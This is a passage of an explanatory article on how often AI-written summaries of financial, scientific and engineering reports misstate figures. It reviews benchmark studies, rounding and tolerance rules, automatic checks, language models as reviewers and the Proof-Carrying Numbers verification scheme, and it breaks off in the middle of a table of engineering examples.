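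The rates are rough because there were so few errors. Even if the figures are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 7% for Claude 2.1 and about 4% to 10% for Claude 2.0, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues also tried instructing the models to use only values stated in the report or calculated step by step, to round correctly, and to keep the original context clear. In a check of ten summaries by each model, GPT-4 made far fewer errors with these instructions, but Claude 2.1 did not. The instructions also led GPT-4 to include about twice as many figures.

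### From figures to summaries

A reader usually wants to know whether a summary contains any wrong figures, and a low error rate per figure can still mean that many summaries do. Suppose each figure has the same probability *p* of being wrong and the errors are independent. A summary with *n* figures is then free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

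For Claude 2.1, *p* is 0.0397 and *n* averages 11.56, which gives 1 − 0.9603^11.56, or about 37%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Wrong figures | Figures per summary | Summaries with an error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 6.48% | 11.09 | 52% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.97% | 11.56 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 5.74% | 5.81 | 29% |

GPT-4 had a higher error rate per figure than Claude 2.1 but a lower error rate per summary, because its summaries contained half as many figures. When another prompt asked GPT-4 for key statistics and figures from tables, the average number of figures per summary rose to 18.9. If the error rate per figure stayed the same, about 67% of those summaries would contain a wrong figure.

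Errors in the same summary are probably not independent. A model that misses a table's "in thousands" note can get every amount from that table wrong, and one that confuses two columns may do so in several rows. Claude 2.1's results imply an average of 0.46 errors per summary. That average would mean 46% of summaries contain an error if no two errors fell in the same summary, but only about 11% if errors always came in groups of four.

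*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that errors clustered strongly in the same responses when ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM were questioned about sets of up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. The paper's averages imply about 36 errors in 40 responses. If each tool's errors had been scattered at random, more than half of the responses would have contained at least one, but only 12 (30%) did. Most of these errors were unsupported interpretations rather than wrong figures, so they are only indirect evidence about numbers. Still, a reader who finds one wrong figure in a summary has good reason to check the others.

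### Models from 2025 and 2026

Comparable counts for newer models are hard to find, because most tests measure something other than summaries. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang and colleagues) tested models with questions about company filings, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) did the same with annual reports from 22 countries. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested extraction, and *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested the calculation of financial figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the research organization RAND, 2026) had models judge claims about such reports. Only *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries, and it didn't count wrong figures.

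| Study | Task | Newer models | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions | GPT-5: 43% to 44% correct | GPT-4.1: 27% to 38% |
| Spörer | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6: 88.4% | GPT-4o: 69.2% |
| *Show Your Work* | Extraction | Ten small models: 41% to 79% on four kinds of figure | |
| *FinVeriQA* | Calculation | Ministral 3 8B: 72% | Mistral-7B: 29% |
| Abdurahaman and colleagues | Judging claims | 48% to 54% | |
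| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Summaries | People rated human summaries as more faithful | |

Newer models did better wherever the table allows a comparison, but the scores are a poor guide to how often a figure in a summary is wrong. *Fin-RATE* and Spörer's test both use questions about company filings, yet the best general-purpose model scored 44% on *Fin-RATE* and 88% on Spörer's test. Differences in the questions and grading probably explain much of that gap.

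*Fin-RATE* has 7,500 questions in three equal groups. Some concern one passage of a filing, some compare companies and some follow one company over several years. The models received the relevant passages, so they didn't have to search for them. An answer counted as correct only if it was complete as well as accurate, and many answers were accurate but incomplete. The share of answers with factual errors is therefore closer to what a reader of summaries needs to know. The following results are for the versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with web search:

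| Questions | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 wrong | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 wrong | Experts correct | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 37.6% | 15.4% | 43.0% | 15.4% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| Several companies | 27.3% | 32.4% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 82.7% | 2.5% |
| Several years | 30.5% | 24.0% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 gave complete answers more often than GPT-4.1, but it gave wrong answers almost as often. The human experts did far better than both. These rates cover all factual errors, including those that don't involve a number. Three language models, including GPT-5, graded the answers.

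On questions about several years, 8.4% of the models' errors were trends that the filings didn't support, and 5.0% came from mixing up periods. In one case, a region's share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but the model swapped the two percentages and reported a rise. Misunderstanding the question was more common, at 35.4% of errors. Often the models described each year separately when the question was about a trend.

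Spörer's questions were simpler, such as a company's total revenue or its main financial metrics. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4% and the human annotators 82.8%, but the comparison favors the model. Its score excludes cases in which the search program failed to find the right passage, while the annotators had to search the reports themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers, including its own. An answer about the main metrics could pass if it gave 60% of the metrics in the reference answer, including headline figures such as revenue and net income.

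Spörer also reports a hallucination rate, which was 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate excludes numbers taken from the wrong row or year of a table, which the grader counted as errors but not hallucinations. The same model's accuracy was much lower, at 76.6%. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, had a higher hallucination rate of 1.7%. The newer Gemini also made more mistakes in parts of the extraction study by Farr and colleagues. Both results are reasons not to assume that models improve steadily.

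The RAND result looks poor, but it came from a preliminary test with a demanding scale. The models had to place each claim in one of six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish, for example, unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones. A model could recognize that a claim was flawed and still choose the wrong category. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Eight models compared 1,453 citations with passages from the cited papers and labeled each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. With reasoning switched on, the models scored 47 to 60 out of 100. When the same answers were scored only on whether they distinguished correct citations from incorrect ones, the scores rose to between 92 and 97.

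In *Show Your Work*, ten small models correctly extracted 79.2% of current-period figures from financial statements, but only 46.0% of figures for business segments and 41.4% of numbers in prose. This is evidence against the idea that models extract figures more reliably from sentences than from tables, though a model writing a summary can choose the clearest sentences. Of the 944 wrong answers that the models gave confidently, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item.

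Small models have also become better at calculating, but when Ministral 3 8B got a change wrong in *FinVeriQA*, it always dropped the minus sign, so a fall of 11.30%, for example, became a rise of 11.30%. GPT-5 did much better than either small model. *FinVerBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, *FAITH* (2025), top models scored 95.6% on simple lookups but near 0% on calculations with several variables. But Du and Tang's models calculated ratios almost perfectly from labeled figures, so the difficulty of a calculation seems to depend heavily on how a test presents it.

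Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues come closest to measuring how often figures are wrong, because they had people rate summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The documents included scientific papers and European laws. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. The faithfulness rating covers every kind of claim, so a single wrong digit might barely affect it.

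Newer models probably get fewer figures wrong than the models of 2023, given their better scores on questions and calculations. But none of these studies measures how much the error rate in summaries has fallen.

### Is 300 close enough to 278?

A count of wrong figures also depends on how much rounding the checker accepts. Three of Claude 2.1's ten errors in the 2024 study were rounding errors, so a checker who accepted them would have found an error rate of 2.8% instead of 3.97%.

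Liu, Zhou and colleagues report a case in which a model and human annotators disagreed about whether a rounded figure was an error. According to the source passage, a new dataset had 1,593 annotations and an older one had 1,315. According to the citation, the new dataset had 300 more. The annotators labeled this a numeric error because the difference is 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also calculated 278, but it accepted the citation and called 300 "a reasonable approximation". The researchers conclude that the model calculated correctly but applied too loose a standard.

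The model's answer is defensible. 278 rounds to 300 to the nearest hundred, and the new dataset is a little over a fifth larger either way (21% or 23%). But the citation left out the word "about", so a reader could take 300 as exact, subtract it from 1,593 and wrongly conclude that the older dataset had 1,293 annotations. Even with "about", the annotators might have counted the number as an error, because their definition of a numeric error, altering a key value, makes no allowance for rounding.

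For the dataset's 85 numeric errors, the eight models scored between 73 and 87 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Only one example of this kind has been published, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from models accepting too much rounding. The test also measures only how well models check citations, not how often they round too much in their own summaries.

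### Why one percentage fails

The simplest rule is to accept any figure within a fixed percentage of the source. Li and Liu allowed a deviation of 1% in their calculation test, for example. Here is how that tolerance would treat three invented cases:

| Source | Summary | Deviation | Accepted at 1%? | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $412.5 million | About $400 million | 3.0% | No | Little, if the reader wants only a general idea |
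| Debt of 4.03 times earnings, when a loan allows at most 4 | Debt of 4.0 times earnings | 0.7% | Yes | Hides a breach of the loan's terms |
| Pressure of 10.04 bar in a tank with a limit of 10 | Pressure of 10 bar | 0.4% | Yes | Hides that the pressure exceeded the limit |

The rule rejects the harmless figure and accepts the two harmful ones, both of which are correctly rounded. A tolerance of 0.1% would catch both harmful figures, but it would also reject "about $410 million" and still miss a pressure of 10.005 bar. A value can exceed a limit by any amount, however small, so no tolerance above zero would catch every harmful figure.

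A percentage tolerance can also let a false trend through. Suppose a checker accepts deviations of up to *t* in either direction. A summary can then overstate the earlier figure and understate the later one, and both will pass. A rise will look like a fall if the true ratio of the later figure to the earlier one is less than

(1 + *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

With a tolerance of 1% on each figure, a summary can turn growth of less than about 2% into a decline. With 5%, it can do the same to growth of up to 10.5%, which includes the invented company's rise in revenue from $375 million to $412.5 million. A summary could give those two figures as $393 million and $392 million, and a checker who looked at them separately would accept both.

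The rule is too strict for figures near zero. If a summary gives sales growth as 0.2% when it was 0.1%, the deviation is 100%, although few readers would care.

*FormaFin* (2026) avoids some of these problems by setting a separate tolerance for each quantity. It checks answers about covenants, which are conditions that a borrower must meet, such as a maximum level of debt. An answer must correctly state whether the company meets the condition. Its figure for the company's distance from the limit may be off by 0.5 points, and its figure for the amount the company can still borrow may be off by 0.5% of the company's current debt. Under such rules, a summary could round 4.03 to 4.0 as long as it also stated that the company had broken the limit.

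For summaries in general, a reasonable rule would be to accept a figure if it is correctly rounded to the precision shown and the rounding doesn't change its sign, the direction of a trend or its position relative to a limit. The last condition is the hardest to apply because the limit may be in a different document. For instance, a loan agreement can limit a company's debt, but the annual report that a model summarizes may not mention that limit.

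### Grading errors by severity

Another approach is to grade errors by their consequences. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, do this for document parsing, the conversion of pages into text and tables that a model can read. Their test doesn't cover summaries, but many of its errors involve quantities:

| Severity | Required loss, out of 100 points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | At least 10 | mg/L becomes g/L, or $4,200 becomes $4,700 |
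| Major | At least 5 | 62% becomes 62 |
| Minor | 1 to 25 | "March 4" becomes "4 March" |
| Benign | None | The same table in a different format |

The final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the parser recovered, and the other starts at 100 and loses points for each detected error. A parser therefore can't make up for a wrong amount by copying the rest of a long page correctly. One parser invented a table of percentages, yet an older measure gave its output 98.6, the same score as an accurate version. The new scoring gave the faulty output 58.7 and the accurate one 100.

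The scoring program did not always follow such a policy at first, because it treated some changed numbers as rewording. When the researchers changed a value such as 35 to 3.5 in 45 tables, the score fell by the required ten points for only 56% of the tables. After they revised the program, the score fell by that much for 98%.

Doulcet and colleagues describe the grades as their own expert judgment, and let users change them. Even their own examples conflict. They say that writing 1,250 as 1250 should cost nothing, but their detailed policy for text classifies missing thousands separators as a minor error. They also left 24 error types out of the grading because the right severity depends on how someone will use the document. (The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own parser came first in the test.)

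How serious an error in a summary is also depends on what the reader is using it to decide. Reporting an operating margin of 12% as 13% might not matter to a journalist, but could matter a great deal to a lender whose loan requires at least 12.5%. Language models are not yet reliable judges of severity. When Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 compare two faulty versions of a page, it preferred the one with the more serious error 29% of the time.

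Errors can also be common without most of them being serious. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-written clinical notes. About 11.5% of the notes contained hallucinations and 18% had omissions, while 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. These errors were not specifically numerical, but a study of figures could also report serious errors separately.

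### A count that would settle the question

Finding out how often figures are wrong would require repeating the 2024 count with current models and more summaries. Researchers would have several models summarize complete filings, papers and engineering reports, with the short prompts that people actually use, and check every figure and statement about a trend. They would set the rounding rules in advance and report error rates per figure and per summary, with serious errors listed separately. Human-written summaries of the same documents would provide a baseline.

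The sample would have to be large, because the rate may now be low. To measure a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, researchers need roughly

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,500 figures

That is about 130 summaries with twelve figures each, for every model and type of document. Clustering raises the number by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of figures in a summary and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same summary. If *r* is 0.1, the factor is 2.1 and a study needs about 270 summaries, whereas the 2024 study checked 20 per model.

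At least two people should check each figure independently, since human checkers' own error rate is similar to the one they are trying to measure. In one of the reviews in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 3.25% of the fields. Replacing people with several language models would not solve this. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) warns that two models can misread a passage in the same way, so that their agreement hides the error. In one of its examples, four models all failed to record a covenant threshold in 220 company filings. Later readings found a threshold in 16 of those filings, and a rule in the shared software had caused every miss.

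Some recent checks of real summaries use part of this design. *Trial Files*, a project that summarizes clinical trials for doctors, compared 30 summaries from late 2025 with the published abstracts. Of the seven items it checked, only the sample size was necessarily a number. The check would have tested quantities as well if it had included the effect size, its confidence interval and the length of the trial.

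## Whether checks can catch the errors

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, a program that scores several drafts of a summary by how well the source article supports their figures, then selects the highest-scoring one. Many summarizing systems of the time already produced several drafts through beam search, which develops likely versions of a text side by side and normally outputs the most probable one.

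Zhao and colleagues trained HERMAN on examples of supported and unsupported figures. They took BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist, and labeled these summaries "verified". They then made an "unverified" copy of each summary by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. A program that only searched the article for the number would have accepted these misattributed figures.

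HERMAN learned from these pairs to estimate whether the article supports each quantity in a summary and whether it supports the summary as a whole. In the training penalty, mistakes about individual words had a weight of 0.66 and mistakes about the whole summary had the remaining 0.34. The whole-summary estimate was better for ranking drafts than the estimates for individual quantities.

HERMAN told original summaries from altered copies with an accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it improved the final summaries only slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured them with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with the journalist's version. Precision is the share of the summary's words that match, recall is the share of the journalist's words that the summary contains, and F1 combines the two into a number that is low if either is low. These are the results for BART, the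 best of the three summarizing systems:

| Draft chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable | 41.5% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| The one HERMAN preferred | 43.5% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| The shortest | 47.0% | 45.5% | 45.4% |

Choosing the shortest draft worked better than HERMAN for BART, but not for the other two systems. Shared words are a poor measure of whether a figure is right, so three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. They all agreed on 19 pairs, and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them. Random choices would do at least that well 18% of the time. In 21 of the comparisons, at least two volunteers thought both summaries were equally unfaithful, and choosing between drafts can't help if they are all wrong.

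The training labels were also unreliable. The journalist's summary was originally the first sentence of the article and often contained details that the rest did not repeat. Over half of the summaries contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set had quantity words that also appeared in the article. HERMAN must have learned to accept many figures that it could not check against the article.

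One of HERMAN's successes shows that a summary can use a figure from the source and still be wrong. An article reported that the tax on insurance premiums would rise from 6% to 9.5%. One draft said that car insurance premiums would increase by 9%, and HERMAN ranked another that said 9.5% above it. All three volunteers agreed with that choice. But the tax rose by 3.5 percentage points, and if insurers passed it on in full, a customer's bill would rise by about 3.3% (1.095 ÷ 1.06 − 1).

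### Searching the source for a number

A much simpler check takes each number in the summary and looks for it in the source. To allow for scale, the program might compare only the leading digits, so that "$412.5 million" matches 412,500 in a table in thousands. It would treat these sentences about the invented company as follows:

| Sentence in the summary | True? | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
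| Revenue was $437 million in 2025 | No | Rejected |
| Revenue was $375 million in 2025 | No, that was 2024 | Accepted |
| Revenue was $412,500 in 2025 | No, the scale is wrong | Accepted |
| Operating margin improved to 12% | No, it fell to 12% | Accepted |
| Revenue was about $410 million in 2025 | Yes | Rejected |
| Revenue rose by $37.5 million in 2025 | Yes | Rejected |
| Revenue rose 10% in 2025 | Yes | Rejected |

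The search catches the invented figure but misses the other three errors and rejects three true sentences. It would have similar problems with real summaries. In the study by Cao and colleagues, most of the summary figures that weren't in the source came from rounding and other simple operations, so most of the search's alarms would be false. The search would also usually miss figures whose meaning had changed, which were the most common type of error in that study.

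The program could also try rounding the source's numbers and calculating their differences and percentage changes. But the reports in that study contained about 480 numbers each, which makes about 115,000 pairs per report, so almost any whole-number percentage would match one of the results by chance. Bing's operating margin of 5.9% for Gap would pass such a test, because an incomplete calculation from the company's figures gives the same result. A useful check has to identify which numbers belong together, which requires some interpretation of the text around them.

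### Automatic scores for factual accuracy

Researchers have developed many automatic scores for how well a source supports a summary. Some programs turn the summary into questions, answer them from each text, and compare the answers. Others use a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, or ask a language model for a rating.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six of these scores. All six did worse when superficial features, such as shared words, pointed to the wrong answer. Adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised most of the scores, often by as much as correcting the fault did. Even adding sentences with no content could raise some scores.

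The most robust scores were GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which were largely unaffected by such additions. But the ratings depended partly on the model's own knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources that contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. Something similar could happen when a company restates last year's profit and the model has memorized the old figure.

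Long reports are harder to score because many of these programs can't read a whole document at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a common solution, which is to score each summary sentence against the most similar passages in the source and keep the highest score. The summary's score is the average of its sentence scores.

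Averaging the scores of all sentences can hide a wrong figure. If nine sentences score 0.95 and the one with the wrong figure scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86. Counting only each sentence's highest score against the source passages can also hide a wrong figure, because a false sentence about revenue in 2025 might pass by scoring well against a passage about 2024.

Mujahid and colleagues applied six scores to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. Rewording a summary without changing its meaning often changed its score. The scores were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source. Company filings are full of such claims because they report the same items for several years and divisions.

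These studies covered claims of all kinds, and there is less evidence about changed numbers. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) tested more than 20 language models and two specialized scores on 4,241 summaries, half of which contained a planted error. The best model judged 74% of the summaries correctly. The specialized scores were correct for 57% and 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But Thorat and colleagues excluded changes to numbers and dates because they considered them trivial. A changed digit may be easy to detect if the source has only one figure it could refer to, but it is less clear that a model would detect last year's figure in place of this year's.

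Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa, in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, report that even recent language models had difficulty detecting automatically generated errors in numbers. Detecting such errors often requires common sense, so the task differs from comparing a claim with a source. The citation test by Liu, Zhou and colleagues is closer to that comparison because the models were given the relevant passage. Their scores on numeric errors were good but far from perfect.

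### Language models as reviewers

The best case for using language models as reviewers comes from radiology. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, planted 397 errors in 100 reports, left another 20 reports unchanged, and asked four models to list the errors. The numerical errors included transposed digits, misplaced decimal commas, miscalculations and wrong units.

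| Type of error | Found, average of four models | Found by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 88% | 95% |
| Words missing from or added to the impression | 83% | 93% |
| Typographical | 75% | 83% |
| Mismatch between findings and impression | 73% | 76% |
| Interpretation | 70% | 78% |

The models found numerical errors significantly more often than any other type except missing or added words, and they raised only one false alarm in 80 readings of unchanged reports. But the task was fairly easy, because the reports averaged about 200 words and the prompt described each type of error in advance. A misplaced comma in a measurement can also produce a size that is impossible for the organ, which a model could detect without comparing anything.

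The results for the impression are a better guide to summaries. The impression is the radiologist's summary of the findings, so checking it against them is much like checking a summary against its source. The models found 73% of the mismatches between the two, which included wrong locations and wrongly named body parts. They found 83% of the errors in which a missing or added word changed the meaning of the impression. This suggests that a model can often notice a lost qualifier, at least when the full text is only a few lines away.

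Financial statements gave much worse results, mainly because of false alarms. *FinVerBench* used the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. The test changed one figure at a time, to create one of four kinds of error:

- In an arithmetic error, the items no longer add up to their total.
- In a cross-statement error, a figure such as net income differs between two statements.
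- In a year-on-year error, last year's closing balance differs from this year's opening balance.
- In a magnitude error, a single value is off by a set percentage.

Fourteen models received 62 sets of statements with an error and 43 without. They had to decide whether each set contained an inconsistency.

| Reviewer | Errors found | False alarms on correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
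| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
| A program with 15 fixed rules | 52% | 0% |

Seven of the models called every set of statements inconsistent. They caught every error but were useless as checks, because they also flagged every correct set. Two more, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, called 95% of the correct statements inconsistent.

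In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated a discrepancy, but the discrepancy was harmless. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the stated total of $35.0 billion for current assets as wrong. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt encouraged this mistake because it included an instruction to check such totals but no warning that items might be missing. A better prompt might greatly reduce the false alarms.

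Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also misleading, because decimals often gave the planted errors away, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. With the decimals rounded off, Claude found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. But the test had only 43 correct statements, so Claude's true rate of false alarms could be as high as 8%.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100 summaries contain a wrong figure and that a reviewer performs as these models did on the rounded statements. Qwen, which found 84% of the rounded errors, would correctly flag about eight summaries and wrongly flag about 67, so only one alarm in nine would be real. Claude would also correctly flag about eight, with zero to seven false alarms. Someone who had to investigate 67 false alarms would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

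The fixed-rule program had the opposite weakness. In the full set of 1,942 planted errors, it caught every cross-statement error but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14% of year-on-year errors, because it could find only violations of its 15 rules. With twice as many rules, it caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. Like GPT-4.1's checks, the added rules were valid only if the statements listed every item.

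He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested models on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The hardest kind of error required reasoning across the document. In one example, the text gives passenger growth as 10.9%, but a later table shows 5.7%.

| Reviewer | Reasoning errors found | Share of alarms that were right |
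|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 41% |
| Human reviewers | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than the human reviewers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. Some of these were partly right, but an answer counted only if it also named the correct type of error. For example, GPT-4o flagged that a waste plant's capacity was wrongly given in "square meters per day", but labeled this a format error instead of a unit error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

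The best F1 score was about 60% for industry research reports, which are short, but under 10% for bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the test. The two types also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer that does well on a page of text may do badly on a complete filing.

Some apparent false alarms may also be real errors that nobody planted. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted in long technical documents. It also made 196 suggestions of its own on 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of these (69%) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. A test that counts only planted errors would score these findings as false alarms.

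### Consistency and agreement with the source

Most of these tests measure whether a model can find a contradiction within one document, but a summary can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. For example, "Revenue was $412,500 in 2025, up 10%" is internally consistent, so a reviewer needs the source to see that the scale is wrong.

Having the source should make checking easier, since the reviewer can compare the summary with the correct figure instead of having to infer that something is wrong. But the reviewer has to find that figure and match it to the right period, item and scale. A model that reads the same badly laid-out table as the summarizer may make the same mistake and approve the error. Structured filings would help here, as they do with extraction.

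Checking the source report for internal contradictions is still useful. If the report's text gives growth as 10.9% and its table shows 5.7%, a model could faithfully summarize either figure. Comparing the summary with the report wouldn't reveal which figure is right, and might not reveal the conflict.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Another approach removes language models from the checking of figures. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a 2025 paper by Aivin Solatorio of the World Bank, sets out rules for how a program should display figures. It gives the example of a user who asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024.

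The system retrieves the answer from a database as a structured claim. The claim contains an identifier (0328), the indicator (annual growth in gross domestic product), the country, the year and the value (5.69201612823412%). The model then writes its answer in ordinary sentences, but it has to put each retrieved number inside a tag that gives the claim's identifier.

Next, an ordinary program called the verifier reads the tag, looks up claim 0328 and compares the two numbers under a stated rule. The user sees the number with a verified mark if they match, and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears without a mark, even if it is correct. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" or adding a tick, because the program that displays the answer ignores such text.

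The rule can require an exact match or allow rounding. Under Solatorio's rounding rule, the verifier rounds both the stored value and the number in the answer to the same number of decimal places, and accepts the answer if the results are equal:

| Number in the answer | Exact match | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 5.7% | Warning | Verified | Verified |
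| 6% | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4% | Warning | Warning | Verified |

The first row is from Solatorio's demonstration, in which the model wrote 5.69% and the exact rule produced a warning about a correctly rounded figure. The last row shows a fault in the rounding rule. Since 6.4 also rounds to 6, the verifier would accept a wrong figure. A better rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the answer shows. This would accept 5.69%, 5.7% and 6%, but reject 6.4%.

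Even 6% is debatable. The whole-number rule would mark it as verified, but Solatorio gives a model's answer of 6% for this same growth rate as an example of a false figure. Whether a figure passes therefore depends heavily on the rule chosen. Solatorio suggests exact matches for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth, and proposes that the organizations that publish data could set the rules.

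Another rule accepts equivalent forms, such as "412.5 million" for 412,500,000, but would still catch the summary that gave the revenue as $412,500. A further rule accepts a number within a set tolerance, but only if the answer includes a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 5%, "about $400 million" would pass for revenue of $412.5 million, but "$400 million" would not.

Solatorio proves that no number can receive the mark unless it matches a claim under the chosen rule. The proof is short because the program is built to work that way. The proof doesn't show how useful the system would be in practice, which depends on how often models use the tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers reasonably well, but gives no figures.

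The method also needs a database of claims. Company filings in XBRL could supply one, but somebody would first have to extract the figures from most scientific papers and engineering documents, and a mistake at that stage would make the verifier approve a wrong number. A calculated figure, such as the 10% in "Revenue rose 10%", would appear without a mark because it is not a stored value. Solatorio suggests that a later version could calculate such figures from the claims.

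### Verified numbers in misleading summaries

The verifier compares numbers but doesn't check the sentence around them. If the model wrote that the economy of *Indonesia* grew by 5.7% and tagged the figure with claim 0328, the number would match and receive the mark. "Revenue was $375 million in 2025" would also pass if the model tagged it with the claim for 2024. Readers could discover the mistake in the claim's details, which the system displays on request, but they may be less likely to look when a figure already has a mark. Solatorio warns that users might take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

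Proof-Carrying Numbers is therefore good at catching invented figures and scale errors but poor at catching misattributed figures. It also does not catch false trends. If operating margin fell to 12%, the sentence "Operating margin improved to 12%" would still pass, because the number is correct and only the verb is wrong.

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines rules with a language model, explores collections of documents and writes reports on what it finds. One agent looks for an interesting finding, and a second agent checks the evidence for it in the same sources. If the evidence is too weak, the second agent sends the finding back with comments. Only approved findings go into a report. The paper also evaluates the reports with a rule-based score for numeric grounding, meaning how well the evidence supports the figures, and describes this grounding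 as strong.

Nomad's second agent can assess the meaning of a sentence, which Solatorio's verifier can't. But it checks a short statement of the finding before the system writes the full report, so the system could still get a figure wrong when it writes the report. The grounding score is calculated after that, but a score for a whole report helps a reader less than a mark on each number, because a high score doesn't guarantee that the figure the reader needs is right.

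Good grounding also doesn't show that an argument is sound. One of Nomad's starting hypotheses, which the second agent had not yet checked, was that the COVID-19 pandemic set off a chain of harm partly by reducing workers' share of income. According to the cited source, this share rose briefly in 2020, returned to its earlier level in 2021 and fell to 52.3% in 2022. A report could quote the 52.3% correctly and still give a misleading account of the pandemic's effects.

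An omission is even harder to catch, because there is no number to check. A summary of the invented company might read, "Revenue rose to $412.5 million in 2025, and the company expects up to $450 million in 2026." Both figures would pass every check described so far, but the summary leaves out the 12% fall in operating profit and the possibility that revenue will shrink.

To find such gaps, a check has to start from the source and look for what the summary left out. The tags in Proof-Carrying Numbers could make this easier, since a program could list the claims that a summary didn't use. But a summary that uses eleven of a report's 480 figures leaves out nearly all of them, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. A lender could require every summary to include operating profit, total debt and both ends of any forecast range. A fixed list like this would catch the omissions in the example,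 but not an unusual item that nobody had thought to put on it.

Language models can look for missing context without a list, for example by auditing several candidate summaries. In the auditing experiment, about a fifth of the decisions still differed from those based on the full source. Models also sometimes point out omissions unprompted. Thorat and colleagues examined 350 faulty explanations of planted errors and found that 15% cited details missing from the summary instead of identifying the error. These answers counted as wrong in the test, but a reader about to make a decision might want to know what is missing.

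## Engineering documents and plans summarized for review

Many of the figures in an engineering report are limits, tolerances or rates, and they can mislead badly when a summary drops the words around them. Suppose a cooling system needs a flow of at least 9.6 liters per second. If a summary gives the flow as "9.6 liters per second", the reader can't tell whether a higher or a lower flow would be the problem. The reader also needs the missing words to know whether rounding is safe. Rounding 9.6 up to 10 is safe for a minimum, but it raises a maximum above what the design allows.

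Here are some other invented examples:

| Report | Summary | What the summary hides |
|---|---|---|
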